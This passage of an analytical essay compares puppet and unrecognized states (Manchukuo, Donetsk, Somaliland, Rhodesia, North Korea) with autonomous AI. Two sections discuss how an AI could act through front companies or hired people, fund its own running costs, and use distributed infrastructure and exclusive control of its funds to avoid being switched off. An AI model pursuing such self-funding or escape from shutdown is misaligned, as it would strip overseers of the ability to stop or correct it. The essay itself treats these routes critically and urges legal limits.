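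The commission reached Manchuria in April 1932. Japanese military police followed its members, and Japanese officers stood beside Puyi when he received Lytton and handed over a statement that Itagaki had written. The Kwantung Army's chief of staff suggested seizing the customs service during the visit "in order to display the independence of Manchukuo". Interviews were of little use under these conditions, but *After the Enquiry*, part of an online history of the dispute, recounts that many people wrote to the commission despite their fear. About 1,550 letters arrived, and all but two were hostile to the new government. People who write letters of complaint are not a fair sample of a population, but these writers were taking a risk.

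The commission's report found that Manchukuo could not have been formed without Japanese troops and officials. Time's *Five Wise Westerners* quoted that passage for American readers. The report was otherwise fairly sympathetic to Japan. It acknowledged that Japan had invested heavily in Manchuria and that the Chinese administration had not fully protected non-Chinese residents. It recommended an autonomous Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty, with foreign advisers, at least one of them Japanese.

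On 7 January 1932, before the report appeared, US Secretary of State Henry Stimson notified Japan and China that his government would not accept the legality of any situation, or recognize any treaty, that impaired American treaty rights in China or came about in breach of the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty renouncing war. This refusal to recognize the gains of unlawful force became known as the Stimson doctrine, the model for later non-recognition policies. The League's Assembly adopted the same rule for its members in March 1932. On 24 February 1933 it approved a report on the dispute by 42 votes to 1, with Japan against and Siam abstaining. The report found that Japanese officials held the main political and administrative power in Manchukuo and that the vast majority of the population did not support the government. Those findings cover both parts of the test for puppet states that Caspersen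 cites. A month later, Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

The policy of non-recognition carried no further penalty and did not remove Japan, which kept Manchuria for another twelve years. El Salvador recognized Manchukuo in 1934, and the Soviet Union sold Manchukuo its share of a major railway in 1935. Italy, Franco's Spain and Germany recognized the new state in 1937 and 1938, followed by several other countries allied to Germany or Japan. The Chinese government in Nanjing, which Japan had also set up, recognized it in 1940. But most states never did, so China's legal title was still intact when the Soviet army overran Manchuria in August 1945, and nobody had to argue about ownership once Japan was gone.

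### Who appointed, armed and paid the Donetsk leaders

The first prime minister of the DPR, Alexander Borodai, was a political consultant from Moscow. Its first military commander, Igor Girkin, had been an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. From June to August 2014, Borodai was in touch almost daily with Vladislav Surkov, an adviser to President Putin, and called him "our man in the Kremlin", according to The Hague District Court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing*. In August, people from the region replaced both men, and a local commander, Alexander Zakharchenko, became leader. This made the republic look more Ukrainian, but the European Court of Human Rights found that the choice of leaders still required Russia's approval. Völkerrechtsblog's *Questions of Extraterritorial Jurisdiction in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2023) analyzes that decision.

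The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) contains the most detailed findings on weapons and command. Senior Russian military figures held command positions among the separatists from the outset. Russia supplied weapons on a large scale, including the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in July 2014, killing 298 people. When the Ukrainian army began to win ground that summer, the separatists asked for artillery to avoid defeat. Russia sent it, and Russian troops also provided artillery support. The court concluded that the separatists depended completely on Russia's military, political and economic support. Russia took no part in this stage of the case, so the evidence went uncontested, but Russia had argued the same points at the admissibility stage and lost.

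With a separatist government in Donetsk, Russia could describe the war as a Ukrainian civil war and itself as a mediator. Its ambassador and Ukraine's representative signed the Minsk ceasefire agreements of 2014 and 2015, and the separatist leaders also signed, without titles. Russia then told Ukraine to negotiate with Donetsk directly. Western governments did not believe that Russia was a mediator and imposed sanctions on it, though the pretense probably made it easier for them to keep those sanctions limited.

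Soldiers of a state at war can usually claim immunity for lawful acts of combat, but the pretense left the DPR's fighters without this protection. In 2022 the Hague court convicted Girkin and two others of murder for their part in the downing of MH17. It held that they had no immunity because Russia denied that the DPR's fighters belonged to its forces.

Putin recognized the DPR on 21 February 2022, three days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Syria and North Korea later recognized it too, and on 30 September Putin signed a treaty annexing it. In October, ninety years after Stimson's note, 143 members of the UN General Assembly voted to call on states not to recognize the annexation. Russia has since governed the territory as one of its own regions. A Russian law of July 2023 treats crimes committed against the DPR's interests before the annexation as crimes against Russia's interests,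 which is hard to reconcile with Russia's position over the previous eight years that the republic was not its affair.

### Did the Donetsk leaders decide anything?

Scholars have disagreed about this since the war began. The political scientist Serhiy Kudelia argued in 2014 that the insurgency was mainly homegrown and drew on local anger at the change of government in Kyiv. Jakob Hauter later traced the escalation step by step using videos, social media posts and other open sources, and concluded that the Russian state was the war's primary cause. Girkin himself told a Russian newspaper that the revolt would have fizzled out if his unit had not crossed the border.

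Russia had some local support in Donetsk. In a poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology in April 2014, about 28 percent of respondents in Donetsk region wanted it to join Russia and about half did not. Japan had much less support in Manchuria. It seems likely that locals started some of the seizures that spring and that Russia soon took over. The European court found that Russia was managing and coordinating the whole operation by 11 May 2014 at the latest.

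In *Great Power Competition, Clientelism, and De Facto States*, Marandici (2024) writes that patrons watch a client's military and foreign policy closely but usually interfere less in its economic and cultural affairs. Many outsiders had assumed that the two Donbas republics, Donetsk and neighboring Luhansk, were independent enough to negotiate a peace with Kyiv, and Marandici thinks Russia's annexation proved them wrong. This is convincing on war and peace, because neither republic could have settled with Ukraine against Moscow's wishes. The annexation is much weaker evidence of who handed out jobs or confiscated businesses in Donetsk, where local leaders may have had plenty of discretion.

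### Three legal tests, and why they disagree

So far, "effective control" has meant the ability to govern a territory. International courts also use the phrase when deciding whether a state is responsible for someone else's actions, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

The strictest test of when a state is responsible for a group's acts comes from the International Court of Justice in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' crimes unless it had effective control of the particular operations in which they committed them, or the contras were so dependent on it and so controlled by it that they were in effect an organ of the state. The court found that the contras were not such an organ.

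The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought this test too demanding. In *Tadić* (1999) it had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on the Bosnian Serb army's relationship with Belgrade. It held that overall control was enough for an organized armed group. The state must help to plan or coordinate the group's military activity, in addition to paying and equipping it, but there is no need to prove that the state ordered a particular act. The Hague court applied the overall control test to the DPR.

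The European Court of Human Rights first considers who controls the territory. In *Loizidou v. Turkey*, decided on the merits in 1996, a Greek Cypriot could not reach land she owned in northern Cyprus. The court held that Turkey's large garrison gave it overall control of the area, which made it responsible for the local administration even without proof that it directed each policy. Russia had far fewer troops in Transnistria, and in *Ilaşcu v. Moldova and Russia* (2004) the court held it responsible because of its "decisive influence" and the support that kept the territory's government going.

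Suppose a militia in a breakaway town arrests a shopkeeper and beats him to death. A neighboring state pays and arms the militia, helps plan its campaigns and keeps troops throughout the district. But the militia also has its own money and sometimes ignores advice, and nobody in the neighboring state knew about the arrest.

- Under *Nicaragua*, the neighbor is not responsible for the killing, because it did not control that operation and the militia is not wholly dependent on it.
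- Under *Tadić*, it is responsible, because it has overall control of the militia.
- Under the European court's approach, it is also responsible, but because its troops control the district.

If the killing instead happened in a village across the front line, which the militia shelled during a battle, the answer under *Tadić* would be the same. In 2021 the European court would probably have ruled that the victims were outside the neighbor's jurisdiction, because it held in *Georgia v. Russia (II)* that nobody controls an area while armies are fighting over it. Critics objected that this left the battlefield outside human rights law (Strasbourg Observers, 2025). In its 2025 judgment, the court found that Russia had jurisdiction over people hit by its attacks in Ukraine because those attacks were part of a planned campaign to take territory rather than the product of chaos.

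The tests differ partly because they serve different purposes, and the choice between them can affect the outcome of a case. In 2007 the International Court of Justice considered the same Bosnian Serb army as *Tadić*, but kept to its own stricter test and declined to attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, though it found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide. All three tests may give the same result for Donetsk. The European Court of Human Rights called the separatists "a mere instrument" of Russia and treated them as its de facto organs, in language very close to the strict alternative in *Nicaragua*. It reasoned that states could otherwise escape their obligations by acting through bodies whose independence is fictitious.

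### Companies as fronts for an AI

People could use an AI as their front, much as Russia used the Donetsk People's Republic. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who gives a team of AI agents their first instructions and leaves them to research a market and write forecasts for investors. If the forecasts are fraudulent, it is hard to hold the founder liable for what the autonomous agents did, and nobody can sue the agents because they are not legal persons.

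An AI could also use people as its front. Kolt notes that some platforms already let agents hire humans for work the agents cannot do. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that a founder could bind a limited liability company to follow a program's decisions and then leave it with no human members. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes this reading of the statutes. The model law that many American states follow dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Bayern thinks the company's agreement can override that rule, but a court might well disagree.

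Even if a company with no members were legally valid, an AI using it as a front would need people to sign for the company and deal with its bank. Japan could trust its front men in Manchukuo because it had an army there and could replace them. An AI could pay the company's officers, but they could keep the money and go to the police. Judges who examined who controlled the Donetsk People's Republic could hold Russia responsible. With a company that has no members, they might find nobody to hold responsible, which is a good reason for legislators to prohibit such companies.

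## Somaliland: three decades without recognition or a strong patron

Somaliland, a former British protectorate on the Gulf of Aden, declared independence from Somalia in May 1991, but no member of the United Nations recognized it until December 2025. In those years, no foreign government sent troops to guard it or covered its deficits. Caspersen and Gueudet found that nearly all breakaway territories owe their survival to a patron, and Somaliland is probably the clearest exception.

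Britain gave Somaliland independence on 26 June 1960, and five days later it united with the formerly Italian south to form Somalia. Somaliland's leaders still cite those five days to argue that they dissolved a union between two states without changing colonial borders. In the 1980s the Somali National Movement (SNM), a rebel group drawn mostly from the Isaaq clan family, fought the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre from bases in Ethiopia. Barre's forces bombed the region's main cities in 1988 and killed tens of thousands of civilians. After Barre fled Mogadishu in January 1991, rival factions fought over the south while the SNM held the north-west.

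### Peace by conference

SNM commanders and clan elders met in Burao that spring. The SNM's leaders had not planned to secede, but the crowds outside demanded it, and the delegates declared independence on 18 May. The new government had little to tax except the port of Berbera, which a militia from one Isaaq sub-clan controlled. In 1992 the first president, Abdirahman Ahmed Ali Tuur, tried to take the port by force and failed. Elders from outside the quarrel then mediated, and delegates at a conference in Sheikh agreed that the port was public property.

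The wider settlement came in 1993 at Borama, where about 150 voting elders talked for some four months. They adopted a peace charter that made each clan responsible for security in its own area. Militias were to give up their heavy weapons, and the government would take their fighters into a national army and police. A second charter set up a presidency and a parliament with an upper house of elders, the Guurti, and divided the seats by clan. The elders also replaced Tuur with Mohamed Ibrahim Egal, Somalia's prime minister in the 1960s. Local communities and businesspeople paid for most of the meeting, so no donor could set a deadline.

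Egal needed cash to pay the fighters who came in. He borrowed it, reportedly several million dollars, from livestock traders and other merchants, and gave them tax breaks in return. Many of these merchants belonged to his sub-clan, which also dominated Berbera, so he could collect the customs duties there that Tuur had failed to get.

War broke out again in November 1994, when government troops moved against a militia at Hargeisa's airport, and lasted until 1996. The political scientist Dominik Balthasar argues that Egal used this war to strengthen his government, and that the popular story of a state made by patient elders leaves this out. The conference that ended the conflict, held in Hargeisa in 1996 and 1997, was less independent than the Borama conference. The government paid for it, and Egal kept the presidency.

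### Sheep, customs and money from abroad

Customs duties have usually supplied well over half of the government's own revenue, and most of them come from the port of Berbera. The annual budget was still only roughly $20 million to $30 million in the early 2000s, but grew to around $250 million by the mid-2010s. The World Bank estimated the territory's 2012 output at $1.4 billion, or $347 a person, which was among the lowest figures in the world. Even the larger budget came to little more than $60 a year per inhabitant, and the government funded the army and police first.

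Somaliland's main export is live animals, chiefly sheep and goats for Saudi Arabia. Berbera shipped close to 3 million head in 1997. The next year Saudi Arabia banned livestock from the region for fear of Rift Valley fever. It lifted the ban in 1999, imposed it again in 2000 and kept it until 2009. Somaliland's government depended on port duties and had no good way to replace them. It printed money, which pushed up prices, and delayed spending.

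Remittances from emigrants were steadier. Estimates vary widely, but most start at about half a billion dollars a year, well above any government budget of that period. The government taxes very little of this money when it arrives, but families spend it on imported food, fuel and clothes, and the importers pay duty at Berbera.

### Elections, usually late

Voters approved a constitution in 2001, and in 2003 they elected a president directly for the first time. Dahir Riyale Kahin, the incumbent, won by 80 votes out of nearly half a million, a margin the supreme court later raised to 217. His opponent, Ahmed Silanyo, had armed supporters and a plausible complaint, but he accepted defeat after elders intervened. Silanyo beat Riyale in 2010 and took office peacefully. In November 2024 the opposition candidate Abdirahman Mohamed Abdullahi, known as Irro, won about 64 percent of the vote against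 President Muse Bihi, who stepped down.

Somaliland's governments have twice lost an election and left office, which few others in the region have done. But the elections of 2010, 2017 and 2024 were each held about two years late. The lower house elected in 2005 sat until 2021, and the Guurti, which approved extensions of the president's term, has never faced voters.

### Did the lack of aid help?

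The political scientist Nicholas Eubank argued in 2012 that Somaliland became accountable because it was ineligible for most foreign aid. His reasoning follows older work on medieval Europe, where kings who needed taxes had to grant parliaments. A government without aid has to raise money at home, and people who control something worth taxing can refuse to pay until they get a say in government. His best evidence is Berbera, where Tuur could not seize the port's revenue, so his successors had to share power with the clans that held it.

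The timing supports Eubank's argument for the early years, because Somaliland settled its main institutions between 1991 and 1997, when it received very little help. In southern Somalia, by contrast, a large and expensive intervention by the UN and the United States from 1992 to 1995 left no working government behind.

There are several reasons to be careful with this argument, though. Egal bargained mostly with a small group of merchants, who wanted lower taxes and privileged access as much as representation. Herders and shopkeepers paid duties through higher prices, and nobody needed their consent. Bougainville also had no aid during its isolation, but never built an effective government. Sarah Phillips also thinks the absence of intervention gave Somalilanders room to find their own terms, but she puts more weight on fear. In *When There Was No Aid* (2020), she argues that people kept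 the peace because they knew how weak their institutions were and how easily the war could return.

Somaliland always had some outside help. Ethiopia sheltered the SNM and later gave Somaliland trade and air links. UN agencies and charities cleared mines, brought refugees home and ran much of the health service. European governments paid for a large part of several elections, and from 2012 some of them financed roads and water projects through a joint fund. In 2016 the Dubai port company DP World agreed to invest up to $442 million in Berbera. Russia could probably end Transnistria by withdrawing its support. None of these outsiders had that power over Somaliland, but its later governments did not rely on taxes alone.

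The weakness of the parent state probably mattered at least as much as any of this, because Somaliland could do without a protector while nobody strong was trying to conquer it. Somalia had no functioning central government for most of the 1990s, and the government the world now recognizes has depended on foreign troops to hold Mogadishu against the jihadist group al-Shabaab. Moldova and Georgia both tried to retake their breakaway regions by force, but Somalia has never been able to send an army to Hargeisa.

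### The loss of Las Anod

The threat came from inside the borders Somaliland claims. In 2007 its army took the eastern town of Las Anod from Puntland, a neighboring region of Somalia. Most people there belong to the Dhulbahante clan, and many of them had never wanted to leave Somalia under Isaaq leadership. In December 2022 gunmen killed a local opposition politician. Residents protested, security forces shot some of them, and the army withdrew to the outskirts. Clan elders declared allegiance to Somalia in February 2023. In the fighting that followed, Somaliland's forces shelled the town and close to 200,000 people fled. Clan fighters overran the army's main base in August, and by 2025 the area had become a member state of the Somali federation.

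This was a serious failure for a system that supposedly rested on the consent of clans. The bargains of the 1990s had given the Dhulbahante seats in parliament, but little of the revenue from Berbera reached them, and soldiers could not make up for that. The defeat also weakened Somaliland's legal argument, which depends on having the borders of the old protectorate.

### Israel's decision

On 26 December 2025 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, his foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, and President Irro signed a joint declaration of mutual recognition, according to allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026). No UN member had previously recognized Somaliland, which broke away in 1991.

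Irro wanted Israel's recognition and hoped other states would follow. He also wanted investment. When he visited Israel in June 2026, he sought help with economic development, natural resources, farming, water and security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Somaliland President Abdullahi visits Israel for first time since recognition*. Israel gained a partner on the coast opposite Yemen, whose Houthi movement has fired missiles at Israel and attacked ships in the Red Sea since late 2023. *The world ignored Somaliland for 35 years. Israel didn't* (Ayoub, 2026), a column in favor of the decision, describes such a partner as a long-term security asset.

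Somalia called the decision an attack on its sovereignty. Its president said Somaliland had agreed to accept Palestinians from Gaza and to host an Israeli base, and Somaliland denied both. The African Union, Egypt and Turkey rejected the recognition, as did Saudi Arabia, which buys most of Somaliland's sheep. The European Union restated its support for Somalia's territorial integrity. At an emergency meeting of the UN Security Council, most members criticized Israel. The United States defended Israel's right to decide for itself but said its own policy had not changed.

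Somaliland opened an embassy in Jerusalem on 15 June 2026, allAfrica reported. Few states have embassies there because the city's status is disputed, so the choice was a favor to Israel. According to the Israeli foreign ministry, Israel's first ambassador, Michael Lotem, presented his credentials in Hargeisa in the last days of October, and a cornerstone ceremony for a new embassy followed. WardheerNews' *Israel Opens Diplomatic Mission in Somaliland After Historic Recognition* (2026) dates the credentials to 1 November and adds that Lotem would not live in Hargeisa at first. At that point neither side had announced a defense agreement or a base.

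Israel appears to be the only UN member to have recognized Somaliland as of early December 2026. The Rio Times' October explainer, *Somaliland Explained 2026* (2026), lists no other country as having done so and treats the US position as one of the main open questions.

### Good government or the Red Sea

Somaliland's leaders long believed in what scholars call earned sovereignty, the idea that an entity should gain status by governing well. An African Union mission gave them some encouragement in 2005, when it visited and called the territory's case "historically unique and self-justified in African political history". The African Union then took no action on the case for twenty years.

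The timing of Somaliland's recognition is hard to explain by good government. Its reputation was probably highest between 2003 and 2010, when it was holding competitive elections, but nobody recognized it then. By 2025 it had lost a war against some of its own citizens and postponed several elections. But Houthi attacks in the Red Sea had made the coast near the Bab el-Mandeb strait much more valuable.

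But location alone did not bring recognition either, since Berbera's location was the same throughout the decades when no country recognized Somaliland. The United Arab Emirates got a port concession and the use of an airfield without recognizing Somaliland. In January 2024, landlocked Ethiopia signed a memorandum that offered possible recognition in exchange for access to the sea, then backed away under pressure from Somalia and its ally Turkey. Most governments can get what they want from Somaliland without recognizing it, and with less harm to their other diplomatic relations. Israel had less to lose by recognizing it because its relations with much of the region were already bad.

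Somaliland's advocates combine the two explanations. In *Somaliland* (Saxafi Media, 2026), Bashir Goth, Somaliland's representative in Washington, and Peter Pham, a former US envoy, cite both its institutions and its geography. They have a point, because a port is of little use to a foreign navy or shipping company if the government cannot keep order around it. One state wanted Somaliland as a partner because of its location near the Red Sea, and good government made it an acceptable one.

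### An AI that pays its own way

For an AI, the counterpart of living on customs duties is earning enough to cover the cost of running. Qu and colleagues state this as a condition that an agent must meet over a chosen period, such as a week:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + computing and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

"Expected" refers to an average, so one good week does not satisfy the condition. The last term covers work the agent pays for but cannot sell.

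Their paper cites a developer who reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. It also cites a running cost of about one dollar an hour in certain configurations, reported by the developer of another system, MiniMax M2.5. A hypothetical agent with that income and that cost would spend about $168 to run all week and have about $32 left over. It would lose that surplus if its income fell by 16 percent or its costs rose by 20 cents an hour.

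Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, is better evidence of earning power. It covers 240 projects with a median price of $200 and a mean of $632.60, and leaves out work that involves direct contact with clients. Scale Labs reports that in October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 21.25 percent of projects done to a professional standard, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent. A month later Fable 5.2 reached the 41.3 percent that Hinchcliffe reports.

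At that rate, an agent would earn about $83 per attempt on $200 projects and about $261 on projects at the mean price. In its July tests, the Center for AI Safety let the best model of the time spend up to $150 on each project. An agent that spent the full $150 would lose money on the $200 projects but make a profit on those at the mean price. This is only a rough guide, because the $150 was a ceiling for an older model, and agents may succeed more often on cheap projects than on expensive ones. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also caution that such tasks are more self-contained than most jobs. Still, a self-funding agent looks much more plausible than it did a year ago.

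Truth Terminal, the best-known AI with money of its own, is a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey created as a kind of performance art. It asked the investor Marc Andreessen for $50,000 in Bitcoin and got it. Its admirers then launched a cryptocurrency, GOAT, whose total value briefly reached $1 billion. Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Sovereign Agents* that Truth Terminal received its holdings rather than generating them, and that the social media company hosting its account could have suspended it. Such holdings are closer to gifts from Somaliland's diaspora than to its customs revenue. Qu and colleagues add that most agents of this type depend on issuing such coins, which leaves them as exposed as Somaliland was when Saudi Arabia stopped buying its sheep.

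Money would not protect an AI from being switched off. Hu and Rong argue that infrastructure could do some of what recognition does for a state. If an agent runs on computers that many independent people own, and nobody else holds the keys to its funds, then no single company or official can stop it. They call this infrastructural sovereignty, but it could only partly replace a protector. Many parties acting together might still stop the agent, and Hu and Rong acknowledge that it remains vulnerable to a failure in any layer of the system beneath it. The agent would also still need money, because the owners of the computers want to be paid. Somaliland funded itself while its parent state, Somalia, was unable to impose control on it. An AI that escaped human control would face companies and governments with far more resources than Somalia had.

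## Rhodesia and North Korea: trading under sanctions

Rhodesia and North Korea have had to find trading partners whose governments had a legal duty to stop the trade, whereas Somaliland could sell its sheep openly and Transnistria exports to the EU with Moldovan customs papers. Rhodesia's white minority, roughly 5 percent of its 4.5 million people, declared independence from Britain in November 1965 rather than accept majority rule. No state ever recognized Rhodesia, and the UN imposed mandatory sanctions about a year after the declaration. North Korea has diplomatic relations with most states, but UN sanctions over its nuclear weapons bar it from most legal trade and finance. Both governments kept trading, but at worse prices than an ordinary state would have got.

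### How oil reached Rhodesia

Britain ruled out force. It relied mainly on an oil embargo because Rhodesia had no oil of its own. Rhodesia's crude came by sea to Beira in Mozambique and then through a pipeline to the country's only refinery. Britain imposed the embargo on 17 December 1965, and no oil reached the refinery after that month. In January 1966 the prime minister, Harold Wilson, predicted that the rebellion would end in weeks rather than months. The Royal Navy kept tankers out of Beira from 1966 until Mozambique's independence in 1975.

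Unrecognized Rhodesia lasted fourteen years, largely because two neighbours ignored the sanctions. South Africa had a white minority government too, and Portugal still ruled Mozambique. Neither government recognized Rhodesia, but both feared that if sanctions succeeded there, they might be the next target. Their railways, ports and merchants also made money from the trade. Petrol and diesel came from South Africa at first, then through Lourenço Marques, the Mozambican capital, and later from South Africa again.

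The foreign secretary, David Owen, explained in a debate recorded in Hansard (1978) why Britain had never closed these routes. Much of the oil landed at Lourenço Marques was for lawful customers in South Africa, Botswana and Swaziland. In 1967 and 1968 ministers considered blockading the port, or letting in only enough oil for those customers. They decided such a ration was impossible to administer. A blockade risked an economic confrontation with South Africa, where British companies had large investments, and the French and American governments seemed unwilling to help.

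### What the Bingham inquiry found

British ministers used to blame the French for the oil shipments to Rhodesia. In *1978 Speech on Rhodesia*, Wilson (1978) said he had always been told that President de Gaulle appeared to connive at them. This explanation began to lose credibility in June 1976, when an American church group published a detailed account of the oil trade. British campaigners followed with a report on Shell and BP, and in 1977 Owen appointed the barrister Thomas Bingham to investigate.

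Bingham found that subsidiaries of Shell and BP had been supplying Rhodesia through South African intermediaries. By the time the British government questioned the companies in the late 1960s, they had begun to rearrange the trade. The French company Total supplied Rhodesia in their place, and they gave Total an equivalent amount of oil in South Africa. This took a British-registered company out of the chain without reducing Rhodesia's supplies. The companies told the government about the swap in 1968, and it took no steps to prosecute, as Owen later recalled in an account carried by Insider Zim.

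The swap lapsed in 1971 and direct supply resumed, though the companies' London offices apparently did not learn of this until 1974. In 1976 South Africa's state oil company took over the sales. To compensate for the lost trade, the Shell and BP subsidiaries received extra customers inside South Africa, under a formula based on their previous sales to Rhodesia.

Owen argued that Rhodesia would hardly have noticed if the British companies had pulled out. The argument was convenient for a British minister, but there is good evidence for it. In 1970 Esso offered to supply the whole Rhodesian market at a steep discount. The Rhodesians declined, probably because they felt safer with several suppliers.

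The Anti-Apartheid Movement's *Memorandum on Oil Sanctions and Rhodesia* (1978) proposed holding oil companies' deliveries to South Africa at their pre-1965 level, so that South Africa would have less to pass on to Rhodesia. This was a sensible place to apply pressure, but it would have meant the quarrel with South Africa that successive British governments had avoided.

### What the detours cost

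Rhodesia could no longer use its refinery, so it had to buy finished fuel and bring it in by longer routes. It rationed petrol until 1971. Foreign traders who helped disguise the origin of its exports wanted a discount for the risk, and importers paid commissions. Nobody published accounts of this business, but losses of 10 percent or more in each direction seem to have been common. At 10 percent each way, goods worth $100 on the open market would sell for $90, and that $90 would buy imports worth about $82.

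Sanctions hurt some exports much more than others. Total exports fell by more than a third in 1966. Foreign buyers could easily replace tobacco, the largest export, and the government had to buy unsold leaf and cut production roughly in half. Chrome fared better. Owen told Parliament that it had reached the United States for years before Congress legalized the imports in 1971. Import controls protected local factories from competition, and the economy grew quickly between 1968 and 1974.

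Rhodesia then lost the help of one of the two neighbours that had let it trade despite sanctions. Mozambique became independent under Samora Machel's Marxist movement in June 1975 and closed the border in March 1976, at great cost to its own ports and railways. The closure left Rhodesia dependent on South African railways for almost all of its trade. Mozambique also let guerrillas fighting the Rhodesian government operate along the whole border.

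South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, had come to see the war in Rhodesia as a danger to his own country and wanted a moderate black government there before the guerrillas won. In 1976 South Africa withdrew helicopter crews it had lent to Rhodesia, and Rhodesian freight and fuel began to face delays on South African railways. In September the Rhodesian leader, Ian Smith, met Vorster and the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, in Pretoria. Five days later he publicly accepted majority rule within two years. He spent much of the next three years trying to weaken that promise, but the war got worse, and Rhodesia became independent as Zimbabwe in April 1980.

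### How North Korea earns foreign currency

The UN first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test. In 2016 and 2017 the Security Council banned the country's exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood, capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year and ordered governments to send North Korean workers home by December 2019. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's recorded exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $240 million in 2018.

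Front companies do much of the business that North Korea cannot do in its own name, such as holding bank accounts and ordering equipment. One North Korean firm, Amnokgang, manages teams of IT workers overseas and trades in military technology. The US Treasury has sanctioned facilitators of such networks in Vietnam, Laos and Spain. Foreign tankers transfer fuel to North Korean ships at sea, and banned coal leaves the country in similar ways.

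Tens of thousands of North Koreans still work abroad, seven years after the deadline for sending them home. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea, estimates that they earned the state between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) puts their number between 35,600 and 101,280. Most are in China. In Russia, where many have student visas, they earn an average of about $7,500 a year. The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 percent of wages, so a worker earning that average would keep between $750 and $1,500.

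Some of these workers are programmers who get remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* estimates $350 million to $800 million a year for IT workers alone. The two estimates probably overlap, so they cannot safely be added.

North Korea earns far more from theft. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) attributes at least $1.19 billion in stolen cryptocurrency to the country in 2024, over three times its recorded exports that year. In February 2025 its hackers took about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. Their total for 2025, the latest full year with an official figure, passed $2 billion, according to the American statement quoted in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

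The figure for 2026 will be much higher. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts thefts for the year up to 30 October at $7.4 billion, more than half of the total it attributes to North Korea since 2017.

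### Tracing the money without the UN panel

Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, so investigators can follow stolen coins from one address to the next and look for links to earlier thefts. They learn the most when someone tries to turn the coins into ordinary money, because exchanges and banks often hold customer records. Companies that issue stablecoins, whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze them. Analysts track shipping by comparing satellite images with the positions that ships report. Evidence on workers comes from visas, company records and government intelligence. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) describes how the monitoring team combined government submissions with private intelligence and open sources. The results can still be rough, as the range for overseas workers shows.

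Until 2024 a panel of experts, including one from Russia and one from China, did this work for the Security Council and usually reported twice a year. In March 2024, when North Korea was already supplying Russia with shells for its war in Ukraine, Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, and its mandate ended the following month. The sanctions remained in force, and the Council's sanctions committee still maintains its blacklist, but it no longer has the panel to investigate for it. Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026) records that the committee amended an entry on 13 November 2026.

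The 11 governments set up the MSMT in October 2024 to fill the gap. It can publish without Russian or Chinese consent, but it is easier to dismiss because it has no UN mandate and its members are the United States and American allies. North Korea called it a "ghost group" in September 2026 (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). The team notified 35 countries before it published its findings on workers. It asked the countries it named to investigate but cannot compel them to do so.

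Its reports have had some effect. In October 2026 its members and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But China and Russia host most of the workers, and neither has much reason to act on a report by America's allies.

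### Middlemen and the neighbours who tolerate them

Sanctions can be evaded where intermediaries can profit and a neighbouring government lets them. South African brokers and railways had that opportunity with Rhodesia, and Chinese traders and bankers have it now with North Korea. The MSMT found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from IT work or thefts. Michael Barnhart, a security researcher quoted in AsiaOne's *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say* (2026), says the hackers pass stolen funds to Chinese organized crime groups. China and Russia have their own reasons to tolerate evasion, much as South Africa and Portugal did. China does not want North Korea to collapse, and Russia wants workers and ammunition.

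An evader that relies on middlemen gets poor prices because it has few alternatives, and a middleman who keeps the money knows that the evader can hardly sue. Each additional middleman is also another person who could reveal the trade. The American church group's account of the Rhodesian oil trade, for example, drew on documents leaked from inside the business.

North Korea's thefts show that stolen money can be hard to spend. In March 2024 probable North Korean IT workers took $62.5 million from Munchables, an online game one of them had helped to develop. They could not move the money quickly enough, cashed out only $6,220, and returned the funds the next day. The hackers who robbed Binance were much more capable, but they also lost a large part of what they took. By 23 November the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, about 46 percent of the total, according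 to the US Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). TRM Labs estimated soon after the theft that the hackers still held $2.4 billion in assets with no issuer to freeze them. Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026) reports that they were still laundering the proceeds in mid-November. Even after these losses and whatever the launderers keep, what remains is a great deal of money for a country whose recorded exports are worth a few hundred million dollars a year.

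### Did sanctions weaken these governments or entrench them?

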